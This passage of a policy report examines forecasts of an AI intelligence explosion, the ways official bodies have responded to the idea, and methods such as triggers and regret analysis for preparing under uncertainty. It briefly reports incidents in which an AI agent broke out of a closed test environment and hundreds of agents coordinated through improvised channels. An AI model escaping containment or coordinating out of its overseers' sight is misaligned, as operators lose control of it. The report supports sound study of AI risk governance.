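| Zvi Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% | A superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 41–60% | The argument for a tenfold acceleration is broadly correct, if AI does nearly all research | No date |
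| Economists in 2025–26 | 14% | "Rapid" progress is the best description of AI | In 2030 |
| Calculation from share prices | 4% a year | Productivity in the AI sector jumps 2.7-fold | After 2030 |

The average of Erdil's, Legg's and the economists' figures is 33%, but it isn't the probability of any event. Legg's event could happen without Erdil's, because an AI that thinks about as well as a typical person might do little to speed up AI research. It is much harder to imagine Erdil's event happening without Legg's, since an AI better than every human expert could presumably also do what a typical person can. Someone could therefore accept both Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20% without contradiction. Averaging the figures would make it look as if the two men disagreed about the same event.

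The researchers' 41–60% figure can't go into an average because it is conditional. The figure from share prices is a yearly rate, so it would first have to be converted to a figure for a set period. Even then, it would be about productivity rather than AI improving AI.

Only Erdil and Kokotajlo gave estimates for the same event and period, so only their figures show a real disagreement.

### How past forecasts turned out

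Officials could give more weight to figures from forecasters with a good record, but the early enthusiasts have had little success so far. The ultraintelligent machine that Good expected in the twentieth century did not arrive. Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's main dates are 2029 and 2045, so it is too early to judge their forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

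Cautious forecasts have also failed, some badly. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave most of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the few they expected to take longer, but an AI system solved one in autumn 2026, as Patel noted in explaining his change of mind. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes predictions of the best score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model beat the median prediction before 2025 began.

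Wachter and Wachter note that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in four years. This shift, which some people see as strong evidence that AGI is near, is also evidence that the forecasters of four years ago did poorly, and many of the same people may be making today's forecasts. Officials cannot correct for the error by moving every date a few years earlier, because if forecasters knew that next year's news would bring their dates forward, they should already have moved them.

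Forecasters have done better over short periods and on narrow questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly right. The forecasters were largely junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success is a reason to trust their forecasts of next year's test scores, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict a runaway feedback loop, which nobody has yet observed.

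*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that too few forecasts of this kind can yet be checked against events to judge how well calibrated the forecasters are. It also finds that better definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

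### Scenarios without probabilities

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, describes three paths for the American economy up to 2030 without giving their probabilities. By 2030, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger in the "modest" scenario, 8.3% larger in the "substantial" one and 32% larger in the "extreme" one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

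A labour ministry could use the extreme scenario to test whether its unemployment insurance would survive, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing, because that depends partly on how likely the scenario is. Readers may supply their own probabilities, by treating the middle scenario as the most likely or giving each scenario one chance in three. The paper may encourage the first of these by including a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI are close to the substantial scenario. But the survey measures what the public expects, and most of the public has no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

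The word "extreme" can also mislead, because none of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios contains an intelligence explosion. In the model, research still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Faster discovery therefore adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot generate a singularity. Korinek also co-wrote the model with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which automated software research leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. The results differ because the two models include different feedback loops. A government that has prepared for the extreme scenario has therefore not prepared for the worst case.

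### A range an official could defend

An official who has to give a probability should first choose a specific event. One example is AI systems producing, in some twelve-month period before 2031, as much AI progress as five years would bring at the 2025 pace. None of the surveys asked about this event, but an official can estimate its probability in two parts.

The first estimate is the chance that AI will do nearly all the research at a leading company by the end of 2029. A cautious official might say 25%, because many academics expect major obstacles and none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it expects of an employee. A bolder official might say 80%, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would leave two more years for delays.

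The other part is the chance that a fivefold acceleration then follows in time. A low estimate is about 20%, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues for explosive progress within two years. A high estimate is 60%, the top of the range that the median respondent chose for the chance that the argument itself is right. Both answers date from 2023 and are about technology in general, so they are only a rough guide.

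| | Cautious official | Bolder official |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the research by the end of 2029 | 25% | 80% |
| A fivefold acceleration follows before 2031 | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 5% | 48% |

An official could therefore defend a range of about 5% to 50%. Erdil's 20% is well inside that range, although it refers to a more demanding event and an earlier deadline. Kokotajlo's estimate is above the range. To defend a figure outside the range, an official would need better evidence about whether the loop sustains itself, and most of that evidence would have to come from the companies' own records.

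The official should have low confidence in this range because its four inputs are judgements, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. The range will also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

An official can be more confident that the overall chance is above 1%. Someone who accepts the cautious 25% estimate for automation but thinks the overall chance is below 1% must put the chance of a fivefold acceleration after automation below 4%. Few people who have studied the question seem that sure, and a 1% chance was already enough to justify the minister's $10 million warning system.

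## What official bodies have said

Major official statements on this subject have all used words rather than a range of probabilities such as 5% to 50%. In ten years, officials have gone from saying that superintelligence should have "little impact" on policy to warning of a "dangerous tipping point".

Official bodies have responded to the idea of an intelligence explosion in five ways: dismissing it, giving it low weight, placing it outside the scope of their work, reporting that experts dispute it, and accepting it as possible and acting on it. Many of their statements are about general AI that can do whatever people can, superintelligence, loss of control, or extinction, rather than an intelligence explosion itself. An official can accept one of these and doubt the others, so it matters which one a statement is about.

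### Two early American judgements

In October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The committee accurately described Good's loop, calling it both an "intelligence explosion" and the "singularity". It agreed with what it saw as the industry consensus that general AI was at least decades away, and judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

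The committee argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, and pay for research on later ones. This makes it unnecessary to estimate the probability of an explosion only if the event is far away, so the argument rested on the forecast of "decades". A warning system that is useful only if there is an explosion would waste money if none can come for thirty years, but may be well worth the money if one could come in three.

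The committee gave the idea little weight, and the evidence available in 2016 supported that. An AI system had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, but none could do a useful part of AI research. The committee's judgement was also mostly about timing. An official could agree with the AI researchers who that year gave the argument for explosive progress an even chance of being right, and still think it didn't concern the current government. The committee didn't say what would change its mind, though it recommended that officials track AI's progress towards milestones.

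JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, was blunter in January 2017. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes the group as saying that the fame of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". JASON saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It recommended that the department focus on using AI to amplify what people can do.

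This comes closest to a dismissal, although the headline goes further than the scientists did. Seeing no signs of something today doesn't rule it out. The scientists were right about the signs, since the transformer didn't appear until five months later.

JASON also observed that the line dividing AGI from ordinary AI "keeps being shifted by AI success", and expected it to keep moving. That is a problem for its conclusion, because if people reclassify every success as ordinary AI, they can keep reporting no signs of AGI whatever the machines achieve. Officials who want to cite "no present signs" as a reason to wait have to write down beforehand what would count as a sign.

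### The Dallas Fed's two singularities

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks in America's central banking system, is an unlikely place to find a graph of human extinction. Two of its staff drew one in June 2025. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted American output per person from 1870 to 2024 and then extended it to 2050 along four lines:

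- AI is just the latest technology, and output per person keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9% a year.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.
- In a "benign" singularity, machines get smarter at a rapidly increasing rate until they can produce everything, and scarcity ends.
- In a "less benign" singularity, machines overtake human intelligence and "become malevolent", and humanity eventually dies out.

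Wynne and Derr wrote that they saw "little empirical evidence" today for giving much weight to either extreme case. They considered the 0.3-point boost more reasonable and calculated that it would add only a few thousand dollars per person by 2050.

This is a clear example of low weight, but Wynne and Derr don't say how low, or what evidence would raise it. The sentence was still a fair description of what people knew in June 2025. AI systems were completing increasingly long tasks, but nobody had yet measured a doubling in the pace of progress at an AI company, and there was no sign of an economy without scarcity.

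According to a note at the end, the article presents the views of Wynne, a senior economist at the Dallas bank, and Derr, a research analyst there, and these should not be attributed to the bank or to the Federal Reserve as a whole. The chart shows that a central bank was willing to put such scenarios on its website, but it doesn't show what the bank believes.

Sceptics can object that the chart makes science fiction look like an economic projection by drawing a line for extinction next to 150 years of real data. Output per person is also undefined once there are no people. Wynne and Derr could also be criticised by believers for making the idea of an intelligence explosion easy to reject, since they showed only its two most extreme outcomes. An intelligence explosion could compress five years of AI progress into one and then stall, without bringing utopia or extinction. AI could also be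 dangerous without being malevolent. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal very competently.

The gap between the moderate lines and the extreme ones is also large. The 0.3 points is the bottom of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, which has a median of 1.5 points and a top of 3. Over ten years, 0.3 points a year would make output per person about 3% higher than otherwise, compared with about 16% for the median and 34% for the top of the range. Wynne and Derr call the median "remarkable" later in the article, but don't explain why the lowest figure is the reasonable one to draw.

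The article's most telling weakness is that Wynne and Derr discuss the beginning of the feedback loop without noticing it. In the last part, they ask whether AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas, which have been getting harder to find, and mention "intriguing evidence" that it might, including a Google system built to generate hypotheses for scientists. If AI can speed up discovery, it may also speed up discoveries about AI, but they never connect this possibility with the scenarios they set aside a few paragraphs earlier.

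The sentence about "little empirical evidence" was still on the bank's website in January 2026. Anyone who quotes it now should keep the word "today" in front of it, because METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, did not exist when Wynne and Derr wrote. That assessment is not evidence for the end of scarcity or the end of humanity, so they could reasonably defend the same judgement about their two extreme lines.

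### Explosive growth, outside the scope

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, discussed a related case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). The council wrote that AI able to do everything people do would bring "absolutely explosive growth" and transform the world. It called this an important topic that deserves further study, but said it was "generally outside the scope of our current analysis", which covers only narrower AI.

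Their table of estimates nevertheless ends with a figure for it, "≥45%", from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson reasons that an economy normally needs workers as well as machines, and the supply of workers grows slowly, but if machines can do every job, the economy can build its own workers and growth rises to 45% a year.

A hurried reader will almost certainly misread the table. All the other entries say how much *larger* AI makes the economy in total, usually after ten years, while Hanson's entry is a *yearly growth rate*. One line above it is an estimate of 20 to 45% by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. The two figures of 45% look alike, but they mean very different things:

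| | Economy after ten years, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|
| AI makes the economy 45% larger in total, with no other growth | 145 |
| The economy grows by 45% every year | About 4,100 |

A note under the table explains the difference between Hanson's rate and the totals. But the council writes in its own text that studies have estimated a GDP increase of "1 percent up to more than 45 percent", and the "more than" seems to come from counting Hanson's rate as one of the totals.

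In the council's account of Hanson's case, the economy grows because machines replace workers. The machines don't have to become any more intelligent, so this case also isn't an intelligence explosion. The 45% figure therefore assumes a related but different event, and it comes with no estimate of how likely that event is.

The council chose to concentrate on what "can be seen and measured today" because the future is uncertain. Economists may limit a paper's scope, and the council was open about doing so, but its reasons don't fit together well. It also wrote that many measures of AI were doubling every few months, so future AI would probably be very different from today's, and it named five companies that aim to build AGI or superintelligence. By January 2026, the evidence in its own report supported at least a separate study of the case it had left out. Ruling that case out of scope doesn't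 show how likely the council thought it was, so there is no basis for counting the council among the sceptics or the believers.

### An international panel that reported the disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* followed a month later. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but the experts were responsible for the text and it commits no government to anything. They thought AI progress could plausibly continue at its current rate until 2030, or slow down, for instance because data or energy ran short. They also thought it could plausibly accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They reported that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

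Of the five labels, "disputed" fits best. The evidence of early 2026 supported the report, since coding agents were improving quickly and nobody had good measurements of their effect on research. But "plausible" is no more useful for planning than "possible", and this panel, like Chan and colleagues, could have published its members' separate estimates.

### Questions about superintelligence, answers about security

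On 7 September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that one agent had used an unknown flaw to break out of a closed test environment, and that in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated through improvised channels for several days. He added that standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

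Narayan warned that if capabilities advance faster than the techniques for controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". His evidence was sound but limited. The AI Security Institute, the government's own research body, had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But he didn't mention that AI was helping to build AI, which is the most obvious way capabilities could outpace those techniques.

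The same month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". After this warning, MPs asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the dangers of AI, and he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

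In the House of Lords, Lord Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. In his reply on 28 September, Lord Wood discussed rapidly advancing capabilities, "serious risks", existing regulators and an international network that measures AI, but did not mention superintelligence (*Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Wood, 2026).

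Wood took no position, so the answer doesn't fit any of the five labels. A reader can't tell whether the government had examined and rejected the possibility or had never examined it. By then there was plenty to examine, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing. Chan and colleagues published their call for urgent preparation the day Wood replied.

Other governments came slightly closer to the subject. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada and Australia, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China and Britain did not sign. The call reports a warning from "leading scientists and executives" that development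 "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks".

The signatories passed on this warning without fully endorsing it, and they didn't say what would quicken the pace. They were firmer in their requests, calling for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They were responding to the possibility that AI might advance faster than regulators can oversee it. An intelligence explosion could cause that, but so could steady progress combined with slow regulation.

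A week later, Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded to the leaders in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He named the cause they had left out, recursive self-improvement, and called for immediate limits on it. Another intergovernmental text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), followed in November. Its opening is more positive, describing a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

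### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, but leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

The order takes no view on an intelligence explosion, but it makes the subject harder to discuss because it uses "Super Intelligence" to describe existing software. In January, the Council of Economic Advisers had defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence and had described all existing systems as "specialized", so by its definitions no superintelligence existed. The naming order applies the term even to a program that sorts a department's junk mail, which means that the era of Super Intelligence,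 as the order uses the term, has already begun.

This could cause trouble in treaty negotiations. In September Darren Jones, a former British minister alarmed by Hubinger's warning, called for a treaty on "the safe and regulated development of superintelligence", City AM reported. A British negotiator would take this to mean a treaty about machines far more capable than people, which may or may not be built. An American official who follows the order could read it as a treaty about every AI product on the market, and would probably refuse to discuss it.

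Counts of how often US agencies mention "Super Intelligence" will also be misleading. They will show a huge increase after September 2026, but the increase won't be evidence that officials have become more worried. To avoid confusion with software such as junk-mail filters, officials who mean an intelligence explosion should now describe it, for example as AI systems that speed up AI research until years of progress take months.

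### The British prime minister's tipping point

Narayan still sounded relaxed at the start of October. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Two months later his government made the strongest official statement on the subject so far.

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could advance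 faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham read both passages to a committee of MPs the next day, with the hedges intact. The MP Liam Byrne, who had asked the question, published a transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But the message became stronger as other people retold it, and Burnham was one of them:

| Where | Words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
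| The institute's letter | "Highly uncertain" whether AI could build better AI "without any human involvement" | |
| Burnham, speaking to MPs | The prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" | He adds a direction and a speed |
| Burnham's official statement | AI advances "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" | "Involvement" becomes "control" |
| The same statement | "The world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | The uncertainty has gone |

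The change from "involvement" to "control" matters most. A car factory can run all night without workers and still be under its owner's control, because the owner decides what it makes and can switch it off. AI research without human researchers might be similar, or it might be much harder to control, which is one of the main unknowns. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement with the words "without human control", so readers don't learn that this question is open.

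*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, added another error by attributing the words "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the institute's letter. In the transcript they are Burnham's own, spoken between two quotations. Within hours, the press was reporting a politician's impression as a finding by the government's technical experts.

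The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of AI research. By that definition, recursive self-improvement had not begun in November 2026, but by Ord's much looser one it had been under way for some time.

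The evidence supported some of these claims better than others. METR's assessment of Anthropic supported the claim that AI was accelerating development, although Google had reported no significant speed-up in October. Burnham's remark that full automation had come closer is also defensible, given how much more research AI was completing by itself. The evidence for a "tipping point" is much weaker. The phrase implies that people would lose control at a particular moment, but they might lose it gradually or keep it. The Prime Minister's Office also said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which overlooks the forecasts in *AI 2027*.

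Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is alarming and shows that criminals or hostile states are using AI, but not that AI is improving itself, since attackers can do a great deal of damage with a model that never gets any better.

Burnham had also relied on the companies. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and told MPs that even people in the laboratories were worried about the acceleration and thought governments should intervene. Their worry is relevant, but the companies also control most of the data. Byrne pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham answered that his intervention came partly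 from talking to them directly.

The letter would have been more useful with a range and a date. Without them, Burnham couldn't tell whether the directors thought loss of control was likely but had poor evidence for it, or thought it was unlikely but too serious to leave out.

Still, this is the clearest case of "possible and acted on". Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. None of them explicitly covers how much AI research is done by AI, though the principle on openness could include that figure, but only if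 governments ask for it.

The G20 leaders meet under Britain's presidency in November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point that year. If they are right, it may arrive before the leaders sign an agreement about it. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the earlier G20 meeting in Miami.

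On 2 December the Press Association's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported a further change of tone. Narayan, who had wanted less "doomerism" two months before, had suggested he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction. He had good reason to reconsider, because METR's assessment and the institute's letter had appeared in the meantime. But extinction is a different event from an intelligence explosion, and neither document measured how likely extinction is.

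## How uncertainty should shape preparation

Ministers have to decide whether to take particular measures, not whether they believe in an intelligence explosion. A cheap measure needs a much lower chance of an explosion to justify it than an expensive one, so even a range as wide as 5% to 50% for an explosion before 2031 can help them decide.

### Cheap measures and expensive ones

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause $10,000 billion of damage, which is less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. The last column gives the break-even chance, which is the cost divided by the damage averted, as it was for the minister's warning system.

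| Measure | Cost | Damage averted in an explosion | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies report how much of their research AI does | $0.1 billion | 1%, or $100 billion | 0.1% |
| A trained emergency force with its own equipment | $20 billion | 2%, or $200 billion | 10% |
| A halt to the development of more capable AI | $500 billion | 10%, or $1,000 billion | 50% |

The reporting rule is worth having across the official's whole range. Even at 5%, it prevents $5 billion of damage on average and costs $100 million. The halt breaks even only at the top of the range. The emergency force is worth funding at Ege Erdil's 20% but not at 5%, so a narrower range would help most in deciding whether to fund it.

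The other assumptions matter as much as the probability of an explosion. If the damage were ten times as large, the halt would be justified at a probability of only 5%. If only one explosion in five did any damage, the reporting rule would be justified at 0.5%, but the halt would require a probability of 250%, so it could never be justified. Two officials who both estimate a 20% chance can therefore disagree completely about a halt, so each should publish the damage they assumed along with the probability.

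The 1% is the most doubtful figure for the reporting rule. Reports avert nothing unless someone reads them and can act on them. A government that only files them away has wasted its money, however likely an intelligence explosion is.

### Eighteen months to pass a law

Waiting for better evidence is often sensible. Astronomers had time to keep watching the asteroid YR4 because it couldn't arrive for seven years. An intelligence explosion might come with much less warning, because its clearest sign, a sharp acceleration in AI progress, is also how it begins.

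Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law. Chan and colleagues calculate that, for some time after full automation, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today. At that pace, AI would advance by 15 years of progress at today's rate before the law passed. This would be a little like drafting a law for the AI of 2011 and bringing it into force in 2026.

Starting earlier helps a great deal. In the same calculation, progress takes about 17 months to reach the tenfold pace, and roughly three and a half years of progress at today's rate occurs in that time. A legislature that started work on the day AI took over all the research would still be late, but by far less than 15 years.

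AI progress may never reach the tenfold pace. But slow lawmaking is already a problem at the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, because 18 months of drafting and debate would span as much progress as three years did at the old rate.

Fifteen years' worth of AI progress could also bring less than fifteen years' worth of damage. Chan and colleagues point out that scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back new technology even if AI became superhuman. Defence against hackers might keep up with attack because both are mostly digital. Chan and colleagues worry more about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

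Practice can help a government respond faster. *Infinite Potential*, written for RAND (Sytsma, 2026), draws lessons from 26 games in which participants dealt with severe economic disruption caused by AI, and lists the plans and capabilities they thought a government would need beforehand. Such games can reveal, before a real crisis, that two departments each expect the other to take charge. They can't predict a crisis, because the players react to what the designers thought of.

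### Triggers

A government can draft, debate and pass a measure now but bring it into force only when an observable condition, called a trigger, is met. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

The invented halt shows what a trigger can be worth. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 20%. An immediate halt costs $500 billion and averts $200 billion of damage on average, so it loses $300 billion. Now suppose the government spends $5 billion on preparing a halt and imposes it only if a trigger is met:

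- **With a perfect trigger**, the government halts AI development only if an explosion is really coming, and early enough to get the full benefit. It gains $500 billion in 20% of cases, or $100 billion on average. After the cost of preparation, $95 billion is left.
- **With a fairly good trigger**, which catches 60% of explosions in time and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases, the average gain is $15 billion.
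- **With twice as many false alarms**, the plan loses $25 billion on average, and the government would do better never to halt.

A trigger is therefore only as good as the measurement behind it. One possible trigger is that AI completes 80% of a leading company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. At Anthropic the figure was 26% in August 2026. Another is that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard halves twice in a row, each time within two months. Halving now takes about four and a half months. Official bodies could send in outside inspectors if either condition were met, and could require a company to get permission before expanding its automated research if both were.

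Companies would have a strong reason to stay just below any threshold, and they would usually take the measurements themselves, as Anthropic did when it put the speed-up from AI at just under a factor of two. Using several indicators, having outsiders check them, and making the response stricter in small steps would help. The law should also treat a missing report as if the company had crossed the threshold, or companies will find it safest not to measure.

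Triggers are much more dangerous when a government uses them to decide whether to act against a rival country. A note in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. States would have to guess at secret foreign research to decide when to act, and a false alarm could start a war. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

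### Expected value

The calculations above all use the same rule: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. This is the natural rule when the probabilities are reliable, but when the outcomes are extreme, its answer may depend almost entirely on an assumption unrelated to AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the rule to the most extreme case. They imagine an AI that can do all human work and takes over the important decisions. After that, either the economy grows by 30% a year or humanity dies out at once. Without this AI, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. They ask what chance of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept.

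If the planner is as averse to risk as they consider realistic, it should accept a risk of no more than about one in 100,000. If it is less averse, it should accept a risk of about 45%. The probabilities, growth rates and patience are the same in both cases, so this roughly 40,000-fold difference comes entirely from how much people value becoming richer.

In the realistic case, the value of consuming *C* times the minimum needed to survive is 1 − 1/*C*. Someone who consumes a thousand times the minimum already has a value of 0.999, so infinite wealth could add only 0.001. Risking everything for that gain would make sense only if the danger was below about one in a thousand. The paper's planner starts out richer, so the acceptable risk is even lower. In the milder case, value rises with the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling then adds as much value as the last, so endless growth can compensate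 for even a large risk of losing everything.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even in the milder case, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But the calculation assumes an economy growing by 30% a year, which would make up for such a cut in about seven years, so the figure is of little use in deciding what a finance ministry should spend today. The paper's more modest conclusion, that the world should spend far more on AI safety than almost nothing, needs much weaker assumptions.

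An official who wanted to use these results would also have to multiply the chance of an intelligence explosion by the chance that it kills everyone, and the second number is even harder to estimate.

### Precaution

Under a precautionary rule, nobody should take an action that might cause severe and irreversible harm until they have shown that it is safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on AI companies, whereas Thorstad puts it on people who expect a singularity. The two demands are compatible because Thorstad's is about what to believe, while the precautionary rule is about which actions to permit.

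Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that nobody anywhere develop AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. In *AI 2040*, which shares some authors with *AI 2027*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues go further. Their plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and have countries deter one another through the ability to destroy each other's computing power.

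The precautionary rule is attractive because it doesn't need a precise probability. But it needs some idea of how likely the harm is, or it would forbid almost everything. It can also support arguments both for and against delay. If a ten-year delay postpones a cure for a common cancer by as long, the people who die of that cancer in the meantime suffer irreversible harm too. Supporters of precaution have to compare those deaths with the danger they want to avoid, which requires rough probabilities.

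Officials also have to estimate what the delay would cost. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow its most advanced AI at little cost, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. If such an argument lowered the estimated cost of the invented halt from $500 billion to $50 billion, the chance needed to justify it would fall from 50% to 5%, and the halt would be worthwhile almost anywhere in the official's range. The paper also acknowledges that its argument could fail if China pools its compute when the United States can't, if export controls fail, or if America loses its lead by accident. Better evidence about these costs could settle the case for slowing AI before better evidence about an explosion does.

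### Measures that do tolerably well in every scenario

Officials who can't agree on probabilities can leave them out and ask how badly each choice could turn out. One way to do this is to measure regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that scenario. The next table applies this method to the same invented figures, in billions of dollars, for a government that can choose only one measure.

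| Choice | Loss without an explosion | Loss with an explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Reporting rule | 0.1 | 9,900.1 | 400.1 |
| Emergency force | 20 | 9,820 | 320 |
| Halt | 500 | 9,500 | 500 |

This rule selects the emergency force, which has the smallest maximum regret. Applying it doesn't require a probability, but someone still has to choose the $10,000 billion damage figure. If the damage were ten times as large, the halt would have by far the smallest maximum regret. Using the rule also assumes that an explosion is a scenario worth including, which a sceptic disputes.

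RAND has published two strategies that take a similar approach. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) ends with several "no-regret steps" on which a fuller strategy could build. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. "Low-regret" would be slightly more accurate than "no-regret", because even a cheap measure takes money and staff.

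Canada has tried out scenarios inside government. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five paths for AI up to 2030, in which it stalls, levels off, keeps advancing fast, accelerates (perhaps because AI automates AI research), or grows exponentially until it far surpasses people.

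The workshop then considered five scenarios, three of which involved superintelligence. One had several controllable systems, another had a single controllable system, and the third had a system that nobody could control. The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected dangers, not for their likelihood. The suggested responses conflict. If AI progress stalls, governments should encourage people to use AI more, but if an uncontrollable superintelligence is on the way, they should prevent anyone from building it.

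Making AI more reliable and easier to control, one of the measures from the workshop, would help in all five scenarios. If progress stalls, businesses will adopt AI more readily because they can trust it, and if progress accelerates, people are less likely to lose control of it. The scenarios were most useful for finding measures like this one. The report doesn't commit the Canadian government to anything.

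### Keeping options open

RAND's proposal that the United States should pay now to keep its options open is called the "Freedom of Action" strategy. Clark summarises its four parts:

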